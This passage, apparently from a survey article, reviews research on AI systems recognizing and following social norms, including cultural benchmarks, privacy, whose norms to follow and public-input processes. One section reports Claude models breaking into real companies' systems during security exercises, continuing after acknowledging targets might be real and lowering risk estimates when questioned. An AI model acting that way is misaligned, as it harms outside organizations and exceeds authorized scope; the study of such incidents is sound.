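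Li and colleagues removed the list of options and asked 12 newer models to propose actions and give the facts and reasons behind them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to what annotators had written. GPT-5.2, the best overall, got 0.42 for the visible facts and 0.37 for the range of reasonable actions. Most of the other models showed a wider gap in the same direction, so they described scenes better than they identified reasonable actions. The scores measure similarity to the annotators' answers, not the percentage of right answers. When three people each named one action for 30 of the videos, their average similarity to the annotators' actions was only 0.26.

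Models can also mistake an action they observe for one they should take themselves. In a pilot, *EgoGapBench* (2026) took 543 EgoNormia questions and added an option describing something that happens in the video. Models often picked it and their accuracy fell, while adding an unrelated action had no such effect. A hospital robot with this weakness might see a nurse giving an injection and treat that as its own next step.

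### Recognizing a context and acting on it

An agent may misbehave because it misread the situation, or despite reading it correctly. Better cameras would help a robot that entered a bedroom because it mistook it for a cupboard, but not one that knew it was a bedroom and went in anyway.

*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether language models can use the norms they know. It has 5,378 questions about everyday situations in 53 countries and regions, and each question is based on three local norms. Each question has four possible responses, only one of which respects all three norms. The leading models picked the right response more than 90% of the time. But when they had to judge each response separately, the best one judged all four correctly on only 53% of the questions.

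The fall from 90% to 53% is partly due to scoring. A model that judged single responses correctly 85% of the time would get all four right in 0.85⁴ = 52% of cases, if its errors were independent. Guessing would score 25% on the first version and about 6% on the second. The second version is still closer to a real assistant's job, because an assistant seldom has three worse answers to compare its own with.

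In the hardest version, models wrote their own answers, and another model checked these against the norms. Outright violations were rare, at under 1% for the leading models. Their usual fault was leaving norms out, including roughly 30% to 45% of those that people should never break. Some of these omissions may be reasonable, since a good answer about a dinner invitation doesn't have to mention every relevant custom. But a traveler who gets only general advice about being respectful may still offend the host.

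The researchers separately tested whether each model knew the norms by checking that it accepted a norm and rejected its opposite. Models did better on questions whose norms they knew. Yet GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models even though it knew the fewest norms, so missing knowledge didn't fully explain the other models' lower accuracy. Every model did better when the norms were supplied with the question, but the problem remained.

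In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) give the clearest case of a model recognizing a context and then ignoring it. They wrote 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries, most ending in a question about a measurement or a price. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what the thermometer in a picture reads. The model should answer this user in Celsius, but would need to use Fahrenheit for an American.

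When asked directly where the user was from, models were right about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They chose suitable units much less often, while people who played the part of the chatbot did so 91% of the time. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering mostly closed the gap, so the models could infer the background and match units to it, but weren't combining the two steps on their own.

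Miao and colleagues chose units because each country has a definite right answer, which social norms often lack. Units are not social norms themselves, since nobody reproaches an assistant for answering in Fahrenheit. The models tested were also fairly small, and the larger ones did better when told to reason in steps. The result is good evidence that inferring a context and using it are separate abilities, but weaker evidence about how often the strongest models fail to use the context they infer.

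Sometimes working out the norm is harder than following it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated community with arbitrary rules. There, GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without breaking the local rule 90.7% of the time when it knew the rule and 44.0% when it had to infer it. A clue like Fnac nearly identifies the country, but nothing in that community made its rule so obvious. Designers therefore can't assume that the same failure will dominate everywhere, and they need to test both whether an agent can infer a norm and whether it follows the norms it knows.

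### Privacy as a matter of context

Privacy norms depend on context more than most norms do. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that people object to information being shared only when the way it is shared doesn't fit the setting in which they gave it. She called this view contextual integrity. It describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

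Suppose a care-home resident tells a nurse that she has stopped taking her pills. The nurse should tell the doctor, but telling the resident's bridge partner would be a betrayal, even though the fact and the speaker are the same. A robot that only marked facts as private or public would get one of these cases wrong. Checking whether the listener already knows wouldn't be enough either. Even if the resident has told her daughter about the pills, that doesn't entitle the robot to discuss them with the daughter.

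Shao, Li and colleagues tested language models on this in *PrivacyLens* (2024). The models acted as assistants with access to material such as a user's messages, and had to do ordinary tasks such as writing an email. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%. The same models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. Both models are now old, but as in the thermometer test, they could state the norm and still break it while doing another task.

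### Norms for people and norms for machines

The agent's own role is part of the context, and a machine's role is often new. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms that hold between people from norms that hold between a person and an AI system. In Canada, the norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies in both cases. Restaurant etiquette applies only between people.

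A chatbot can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can help a user write an invitation that offends the guests, or it can offend the user directly. Cheng and colleagues tried out a way of measuring both. When their prompts didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms between people in 22% of cases and norms between a person and an AI in 23%. The rates were 15% and 11% for GPT-4o, and 4% and 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models did the judging and no human experts had checked the results, so the rates are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models.

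People seem to hold machines to different standards. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relaxed norms of reciprocity with AI, and suggest that people may expect more deference from it than from another person. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and others described an emergency in which letting one person die would save several. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to make the sacrifice, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. This shows that a designer can't just copy the norms for a human in the same job, although an imagined disaster is a poor guide to daily life in a care home.

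One way to decide which norms carry over is to ask what each norm protects. The norm against reading a resident's letters protects the resident, so it binds a robot as much as a nurse. The norm of returning favors keeps things fair between two people who both have needs, and it is hard to see what a robot would be owed. Other norms may need to be stricter for a robot. A nurse who opens the door at a bad moment can look away and forget it, but a robot's camera may keep the picture, and the resident may not know who can see it. By Nissenbaum's account, the robot's view is therefore a different flow of information from the nurse's. A robot might reasonably have to wait for an answer where a nurse could knock and walk in.

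### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during security exercises. Breaking in is the goal of such exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Which norm applied depended on whether the target systems were part of the exercise, because breaking into systems outside it is a crime.

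The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. It mistook outside companies' reactions for scripted parts of the exercise, as the robot in the lounge mistook a collapse for part of the play.

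Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found that misreading the evidence was only part of the problem. Its researchers replayed the incident from a point just before the harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live.

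During these replays, a researcher asked the model how likely the target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was carrying on in that case, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. But a 5% chance was already a good reason to stop. Harm to a company may count for less than an injury to a person, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner would treat a 5% chance of injury as ten times worse than damage to itself.

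Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model had misjudged what it was permitted to do, and clearer instructions about that might have prevented the attack.

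An agent also needs to keep checking the context after it starts. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. A robot on a long errand may need to check its surroundings again before each action it can't undo.

Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. They hadn't misjudged their context, so the test doesn't show how they would behave in a real setting.

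## Whose norms an AI system should follow

A robot can read its situation correctly and still meet people who disagree about the rules. In a care home, one resident may expect quiet in the lounge after lunch, while another thinks it rude to stop people singing. Surveys can show whose norms a system already reflects, but not whose norms it should follow or who has the right to decide. These questions need separate answers, because a model could reflect American norms perfectly and still be a poor guide to behavior in Algeria.

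### Whose norms the models reflect

The best evidence comes from the 90-society study by Eriksson and colleagues, which compares language models with a survey called the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people rated scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating, repeated every question five times and averaged the answers.

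A model can misjudge the size or the direction of the differences between societies. Suppose the average ratings for kissing in a park are −1, 0 and +1 in three countries. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 ranks the countries correctly but understates how much they differ. If it instead estimates +1, 0 and −1, the spread is right but the order is reversed.

The study therefore uses two measures. The first measures relative spread by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. The second is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship. The researchers calculated both measures for each of the 150 scenarios and averaged the results.

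| Model | Estimated spread, as a share of the real spread | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size and did poorly at identifying which societies minded a behavior more. Some of the survey's variation between societies is due to chance, since a typical average came from only 54 ratings. After correcting for this, the models' estimated differences were between 47% and 54% of the size of the survey's, and the correlations rose to between 0.26 and 0.40.

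The models did far better at comparing scenarios within one society, where the correlations averaged 0.83 to 0.87. They could predict which behaviors people find worse, but not which societies judge a given behavior more harshly.

Accuracy also depended on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey asked what someone who disapproved of a behavior would see as the main problem, and the models did better on behaviors that people called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, though 15 behaviors are too few to be sure. This pattern makes the models less useful to travelers, who probably already know that kissing in public might offend people and are more likely to need advice about talking.

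Errors were smaller for societies with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. But norms in these societies also tend to be less unusual and to vary more between scenarios, and both features are associated with smaller errors. Most or all of the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these features.

The models showed a clearer Western tilt when the researchers named no society. Three models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to those it had given for Australia, followed by the United States. But these default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' own survey answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed societies by closeness to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models were defaulting to their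 own estimates of American norms, which differ from the norms Americans report.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 models with results from the World Values Survey. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society.

### Why the models miss the differences

The models may have learned little about particular societies, or the questions may not elicit what the models learned. Eriksson and colleagues couldn't determine which.

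Asking the models in the local language for 16 societies raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates varied more between societies, though still too little, and the wider differences weren't necessarily more accurate. In a further test with four countries and their four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better in two models but not in the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model picked up the real differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

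Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Rewording the question or changing the scale made little difference.

None of the survey's samples was nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, the correlation with students' ratings was still only 0.30. The survey's results on values such as belief in God also matched those of representative surveys fairly well. The unusual sample is therefore probably not the main reason for the low correlation. Newer models might do better. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below the older GPT-5, but this comparison is a poor guide to progress because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

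### The candidates

Even a model that could accurately identify every society's norms would have to choose which to follow. It could follow the norms of its user, the community it works in, the majority, the people its actions affect, or its developer.

*A/IS culture and context*, a set of extracts from the engineering association IEEE's guidelines *Ethically Aligned Design*, advises designers to identify the norms of the community where a system will work, especially those that apply to its tasks. Under this approach, a user may choose how often a care robot checks on her, because this breaks no wider norm, but a racist user may not have the robot insult other groups, because the community's norms override the user's wishes.

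Developers give some weight to several of the candidates. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The analogy gives third parties protection from harm but no say in the rest of the work. The document also tells the model to weigh legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, but not to favor the company's interests otherwise.

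Standards for a role, such as that of an assistant, narrow the choice further but don't settle it, because people in different places expect different things of a good assistant.

### A guest, a minority, a fading norm and a divided family

A traveler staying with a family abroad asks her AI assistant to write a note declining dinner. At home a short refusal would be polite, but her hosts expect an apology and a reason. The hosts' norms should shape the note, because they are the people it could offend and she chose to stay with them. Her own norms can still shape how the assistant talks to her. Finding out what the hosts expect is the hard part, since a model's default might match neither her norms nor theirs. If the assistant isn't sure, it should say so and suggest asking another guest.

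The host community is a less useful guide when its members disagree. Suppose 36 of a care home's 40 residents don't mind a robot with a camera coming in while they dress, and four object on religious grounds. If the robot followed the majority, it would enter all 40 rooms, even though respecting the four residents' objections wouldn't affect the others. The robot should instead follow each resident's norms in that resident's room. *A/IS culture and context* likewise asks designers to represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one.

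Deciding whose norms to follow is harder when a minority wants to bind one of its own members. Suppose a religious group asks the robot not to take a woman of their faith to the home's dance evening, and she wants to go. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that larger communities often limit how far a smaller group's rules reach. Under the US Constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. By analogy, the group could disapprove of the woman going to the dance, but it couldn't use the robot to stop her.

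Norms also change. In one office, half the staff may still think it rude to take phone calls at a desk, while the other half have stopped caring. *A/IS culture and context* recommends that a system ask people when it is too unsure which norms apply, and that the community or outside experts review any new norm it learns.

Models' general knowledge doesn't help much in such cases. Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. They compared the estimated changes with the differences between an older survey and the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in the 26 societies that both surveys covered. The models got the direction of change right in 46% to 65% of scenarios. Always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right in 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that.

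An assistant can also affect which norm survives. A colleague who discourages phone calls influences one office, but a widely used model could discourage them in thousands. Anthropic raises a similar concern about its model making people's views more alike. An assistant could follow the stricter norm by keeping its own calls quiet, without reproaching anyone who doesn't. This works only if the stricter norm is harmless, and some norms are fading because they were unjust.

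Wider norms may settle very little within a family. Leibo and colleagues note that what is appropriate among relatives and friends depends on their history together, and that one person can do a lot to change it. Suppose a father wants the household robot to tell him when his 16-year-old son gets home, but the mother and son both call this spying. All three use the robot and are affected by it, so a rule to obey its users, or the people it affects, would not resolve the disagreement. A vote would let the son help outvote a parent who is responsible for him, while obeying whoever bought the robot would make authority depend on money. The family needs a way to reach an agreement.

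### What happens if nobody chooses

An AI system may impose norms on other people no matter whose norms it follows. A system that follows its user may impose the user's norms on the neighbors, and one that follows the majority imposes the majority's norms on everyone else. Leibo and colleagues suspect that aiming for alignment may do more harm than good, because it may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others.

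But leaving the question open doesn't make a system neutral. The models in the 90-society study still gave ratings when nobody told them which society to consider. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model's defaults are powerful, even though users can change some of them. If nobody else chooses the defaults, they will result from the developer's decisions about data and training.

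Landemore, a political theorist, complains that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the January 2026 constitution with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use the model.

The objection is therefore strongest against a single set of norms for everyone and weaker against letting communities set their own. But the second approach requires someone to decide which community's norms apply in each case.

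### Bodies that decide what counts as wrong

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay approaches this problem through a theory that Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast developed in 2012 and 2014. Hadfield and Weingast try to explain why bystanders punish violations and how they come to punish the same ones, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. If bystanders reliably punish the same violations, even selfish people have a reason to comply.

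Punishment here includes mild sanctions such as mockery. It usually has some downside for the punisher, and it works best when others join in. If half a village shuns people who water down milk and the other half shuns people who sell it on Sundays, neither group puts much pressure on anyone. The villagers need a shared way of classifying conduct as punishable or not, and Hadfield and Weingast call whatever supplies it a classification institution.

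A classification institution can exist solely in what people do and believe, without any organization, in which case the theory calls the result culture. In small foraging groups, people classify conduct by talking it over. As a society grows, its members disagree more and meet more cases that no custom covers, so they need an identifiable body, such as a court, to give one answer.

People will punish according to that body's decisions only if it has certain features, including clarity, stability, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. Legal philosophers associate much the same features with the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast value them for the more practical reason that people couldn't coordinate without them. Such a body can also change a rule without causing disorder, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory. The arrangement is democratic if the community's members ultimately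 control the body.

The theory explains how a society keeps its norms stable, but stable norms aren't necessarily good. It also suggests how an AI agent could find an authoritative answer when norms are unclear. The essay proposes new Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for AI systems and supply training examples. These institutions would also run a service that an agent could consult while working.

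Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large shop, and a local official urges it to drop one who opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could have a standard requiring its members' agents to ignore political pressure. If the official instead accuses the supplier of unfair labor practices, the agent could refer the question to a human jury, or to a system that predicts the jury's answer. Retailers could choose whether to join the association, while a city or state could make other standards compulsory.

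The proposal's main advantage is that AI developers wouldn't pick the people who decide. Democratic procedures would determine how to select them, much as the law does for juries. Using a model to predict the jury's verdicts is a weaker part of the plan, even though the essay proposes regular checks against real cases, because a model that underestimates how much societies differ would tend to predict similar verdicts everywhere.

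The essay also proposes that AI agents take part in punishment, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. Otherwise, firms might have less reason to behave well as AI agents replace human customers who would have walked away. Having agents punish makes it more important to choose the right community, because enforcing the wrong community's norms could put a supplier out of business, while merely following them may cause offense.

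### Working out what people would agree to

Contractualism is the view that people should settle their differences by the rules they would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should approximate such agreements. One reason it gives is that this approach is meant to stop one party from imposing its view on the rest.

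One way to score an agreement x is to multiply together what each person gains from it:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x),

where Δu₁(x) is the first person's gain compared with having no agreement. The father, mother and son might value two arrangements as follows (the numbers are invented).

| The robot reports | Father | Mother | Son | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time the son comes home | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
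| Only if he isn't home by midnight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Adding up the gains favors the father's plan, but multiplying them favors the compromise, because the son gains nothing from the father's plan and so its product is zero.

The result depends on what the robot does if the family doesn't agree. These numbers are based on the robot reporting nothing in that case. If the father controls the settings and would turn on full reporting instead, the compromise leaves him 3 points worse off than no agreement, so he has no reason to accept it. His control of the robot gives him the power over the outcome that contractualism is supposed to prevent. The formula can't determine which default is fair.

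Nobody can negotiate every decision, so Levine and colleagues would have the system weigh the benefit of a better agreement against the cost of finding it. For each method m, it estimates

expected value of [the product of the gains − the cost of using m],

and picks the method with the highest result. The most expensive methods bring the people together to bargain. A system can also simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or just apply an existing rule.

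Rules are usually good enough, but a system that understands them as stand-ins for agreements can recognize exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the affected neighbors have agreed to a New Year's Eve party. The rule exists to protect those neighbors, so there is a good case for letting the party go on.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases. One type of case concerned whether an agent should open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it couldn't reach. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protected, while in the easy ones it would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone.

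Models told to follow rules gave short answers and did very well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was fell between the other two groups in accuracy and length. The smallest model benefited most from this instruction.

The researchers wrote the cases themselves and set the right answers according to the contractualist ideal. Simulated bargaining was therefore likely to score well, and the experiment doesn't show that real people would accept the results. A simulated collaborator may also consent to things the real one wouldn't. This risk is greater when the model knows little about the people it simulates, which the 90-society study suggests would often be the case. In the family's case, the robot can avoid the risk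 by proposing the midnight rule and letting the three family members discuss it.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people directly which principles a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

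Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. This kept the larger group from deciding the result alone, as it could have in a simple vote. Suppose one group has 70% of the participants, and 95% of its members agree with a statement, but only 40% of the other group do. Overall support is about 79%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

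This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. A small religious community spread across both groups would not be protected. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. They emphasized objectivity and adapting to people with disabilities more, and more often described good behavior than forbade bad behavior. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which set of principles they used. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the express lane, this model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the other declined to judge.

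But the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. People may want a model that doesn't share their views, so copying a community's opinions isn't the same as following the norms it would set for a machine.

The researchers still made many of the decisions. They chose which statements to remove, reworded the rest, and set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and they left each model to resolve conflicts between its principles.

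OpenAI tried a different method in 2025, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive requests. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The two sets of rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

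The 80% figure is only indirect evidence that participants support the Model Spec, because they never reviewed it. The model that applied it had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected its rankings. All participants had to read English. OpenAI's staff and software turned the disagreements into proposals, and after an internal review the company adopted some and rejected or postponed others. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

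### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to deliberate about every question an AI company faces. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. In the main experiment, 746 people took part in three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone.

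Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred sending an agent to relying on the single AI. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

An agent's influence may depend on factors unrelated to the views of the person it represents. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, agents moved the budget closer to their person's wishes when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also varied with the underlying model; Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or had access to a better one, could gain a larger say.

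Agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies in ordinary prose, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. Agents discussing whether a robot may report on teenagers might settle just as quickly on a sentence about balancing safety and privacy, which would not help the family.

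### Who has the final say

In the experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI, people inside each project selected the participants and decided what to do with their answers. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a broader effort, a public forum on AI agents that involves several companies.

Landemore proposes going much further, in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world, which could produce a draft constitution within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace it. Landemore concedes that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative group of people, and that the models summarizing their views are not neutral. The results could be published by region so that a global average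 doesn't hide disagreements.

Companies could still ignore the result. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* therefore suggests that a council of randomly selected citizens choose a small set of model constitutions, and that companies be required to adopt one of them to get federal contracts. That would take part of the decision away from developers, but people in Algeria or Saudi Arabia who used the same models could not serve on the council.

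## Whether knowing norms makes a machine ethical

Suppose a citizens' council has decided whose norms a care-home robot should follow, and the robot learns all of them and never breaks one. Whether its designers would be right to call it ethical depends partly on what they mean by the word.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions do good or harm whether or not anyone intended it. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduce the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in many situations, apply general principles, and find a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do all this and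 also has consciousness and free will, as normal adults do.

Moor wants machine ethics to aim for explicit agents, because they act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. He doesn't think they need to be conscious. A chess program plays well without being aware of the game, because it has the right information and processes it well, and he thinks ethical decisions could work the same way.

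Norm-following machines fall at different points on this scale. The delivery robot that waits in line only because of its collision sensor is at most an implicit agent. Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner looks more like an explicit one, since it stores norms and computes which to break. But the researchers chose the norms and their weights, and the program can't evaluate whether either is right. Moor (2007) allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and the vacuum cleaner seems to be such a case.

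Being explicit doesn't make a machine good. Moor's examples are Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A household robot that took this law seriously might leave home to prevent accidents elsewhere, or block its owner's plans because they involved some risk. A robot that consulted a community's norms would probably avoid these mistakes, since hardly any community demands such behavior, but it could make a much worse one.

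### When a community enforces something wrong

In US slave states before the Civil War, courts and neighbors punished people who hid anyone escaping from slavery. A robot that inferred norms from sanctions would have found strong evidence that hiding them was prohibited. If it had then handed over a woman it found hiding in a barn, it would have followed the norm correctly and done something terrible.

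The robot's reasoning would have gone like this:

1. This community forbids hiding people who escape from slavery.
2. So I should not hide this woman.

The first claim is descriptive and the second is prescriptive, so the second doesn't follow from the first without a further premise, such as "I should do whatever this community demands". Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers slid from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. More evidence about the community would make the first claim more certain, but it wouldn't supply the missing premise. The designers of a norm-following robot supply it, often without writing it down. The premise is sensible for queues and libraries, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

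Members of a community may not notice which of their norms are wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what everyone believes in one age can seem absurd in the next. They expect later generations to find some of today's accepted views absurd too. Their examples include prejudice against Roma people, which the majority holds in some parts of Europe.

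### Moral rules and conventions

A psychologist asks a child whether it is OK for a boy to go into the girls' bathroom, or to hit his brother. The child will probably say no to both. The psychologist then asks whether each would be OK if someone in charge allowed it. If the child now says yes to the bathroom but no to the hitting, the child is treating the first rule as a convention and the second as a moral rule.

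*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) describes the standard version of this questionnaire, which also covers how bad the act is, why it is bad, and whether it would be OK in another place or time. Psychologists have disagreed about when people start to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people rely on others' opinions at one stage and define right and wrong by principles such as fairness only later, as their reasoning develops. Elliot Turiel and others later argued that even young children judge moral rules to depend less on authority than conventions do, and to apply more widely.

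The distinction between moral and conventional rules gives a machine a way to question what it has learned. If permission from an authority can't make hitting acceptable, a law that permits slavery can't make slavery acceptable either. But the questionnaire shows which rules people treat as moral, not which are right. A slaveholder could have answered that people everywhere had a duty to return runaway slaves, whatever any authority said.

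Some rules are also hard to classify as moral or conventional. Driving on the right is an arbitrary convention, but Olson grants that it has gained moral force because people rely on it for coordination. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) discusses a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral harms a soul in the afterlife. Believers treat the ban as a moral rule, while Olson and Forbus would accept it only as a convention. To classify it, they must first decide whether the belief about the soul is true.

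### Why an ethical machine still needs norms

In much of India and Sri Lanka, people consider it unclean to eat with the left hand. A robot that used its left arm to feed a patient there might humiliate her, though doing the same in Sweden would offend few people. The principle of treating patients with respect is the same in both places, but it doesn't specify which arm to use. Similarly, "do not steal" doesn't settle whether passersby may pick up apples fallen from somebody's tree.

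Ethical action arguably requires knowledge of norms. It is wrong to insult people or take their things, and local norms often determine what counts as an insult or as somebody's property. A machine that doesn't know those norms will therefore wrong people, however good its principles are.

The argument doesn't apply to every wrong, since pushing the patient down the stairs would injure her in any country. A decent person also doesn't need to know all the local norms in advance. A nurse who has just arrived from Sweden can watch her colleagues, ask the patient and apologize for mistakes. An ethical machine therefore needs to be able to find out the local norms more than it needs to know many norms already.

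But knowing norms isn't enough to make a machine ethical. Someone who wanted to humiliate the patient would also benefit from knowing about the left hand, and con artists depend on knowing what people expect of an honest stranger. A machine can also follow an unjust norm it has learned, or break a good one. Most work on adding ethics to norm learning deals with unjust norms.

### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known attempt to learn moral judgment from a crowd. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, based it on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgments of many moral cases. They assembled 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from Social Chemistry 101, and trained a language model to predict them. When a user describes a situation, Delphi classifies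 it as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, and adds a short verdict such as "it's rude".

Delphi handled many changes of context well. It judged that "it's wrong" to kill a bear, "it's okay" to kill a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" to kill one to please a child. Crowdworkers found 92.8% of its verdicts on situations it had not seen in training plausible, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had been shown 30 examples. Delphi did less well at telling good acts from merely optional ones. When it had to classify acts as good, optional or bad, it was right 80.4% of the time.

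According to Carnegie Council, visitors soon found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi. Delphi also labeled it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and wasteful only at $15 billion. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms before asking questions.

### What the critics said

Talat and colleagues audited Delphi shortly after its release, and some of their criticisms concern the data. Delphi's verdict was "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule, but Delphi presents both as moral judgments.

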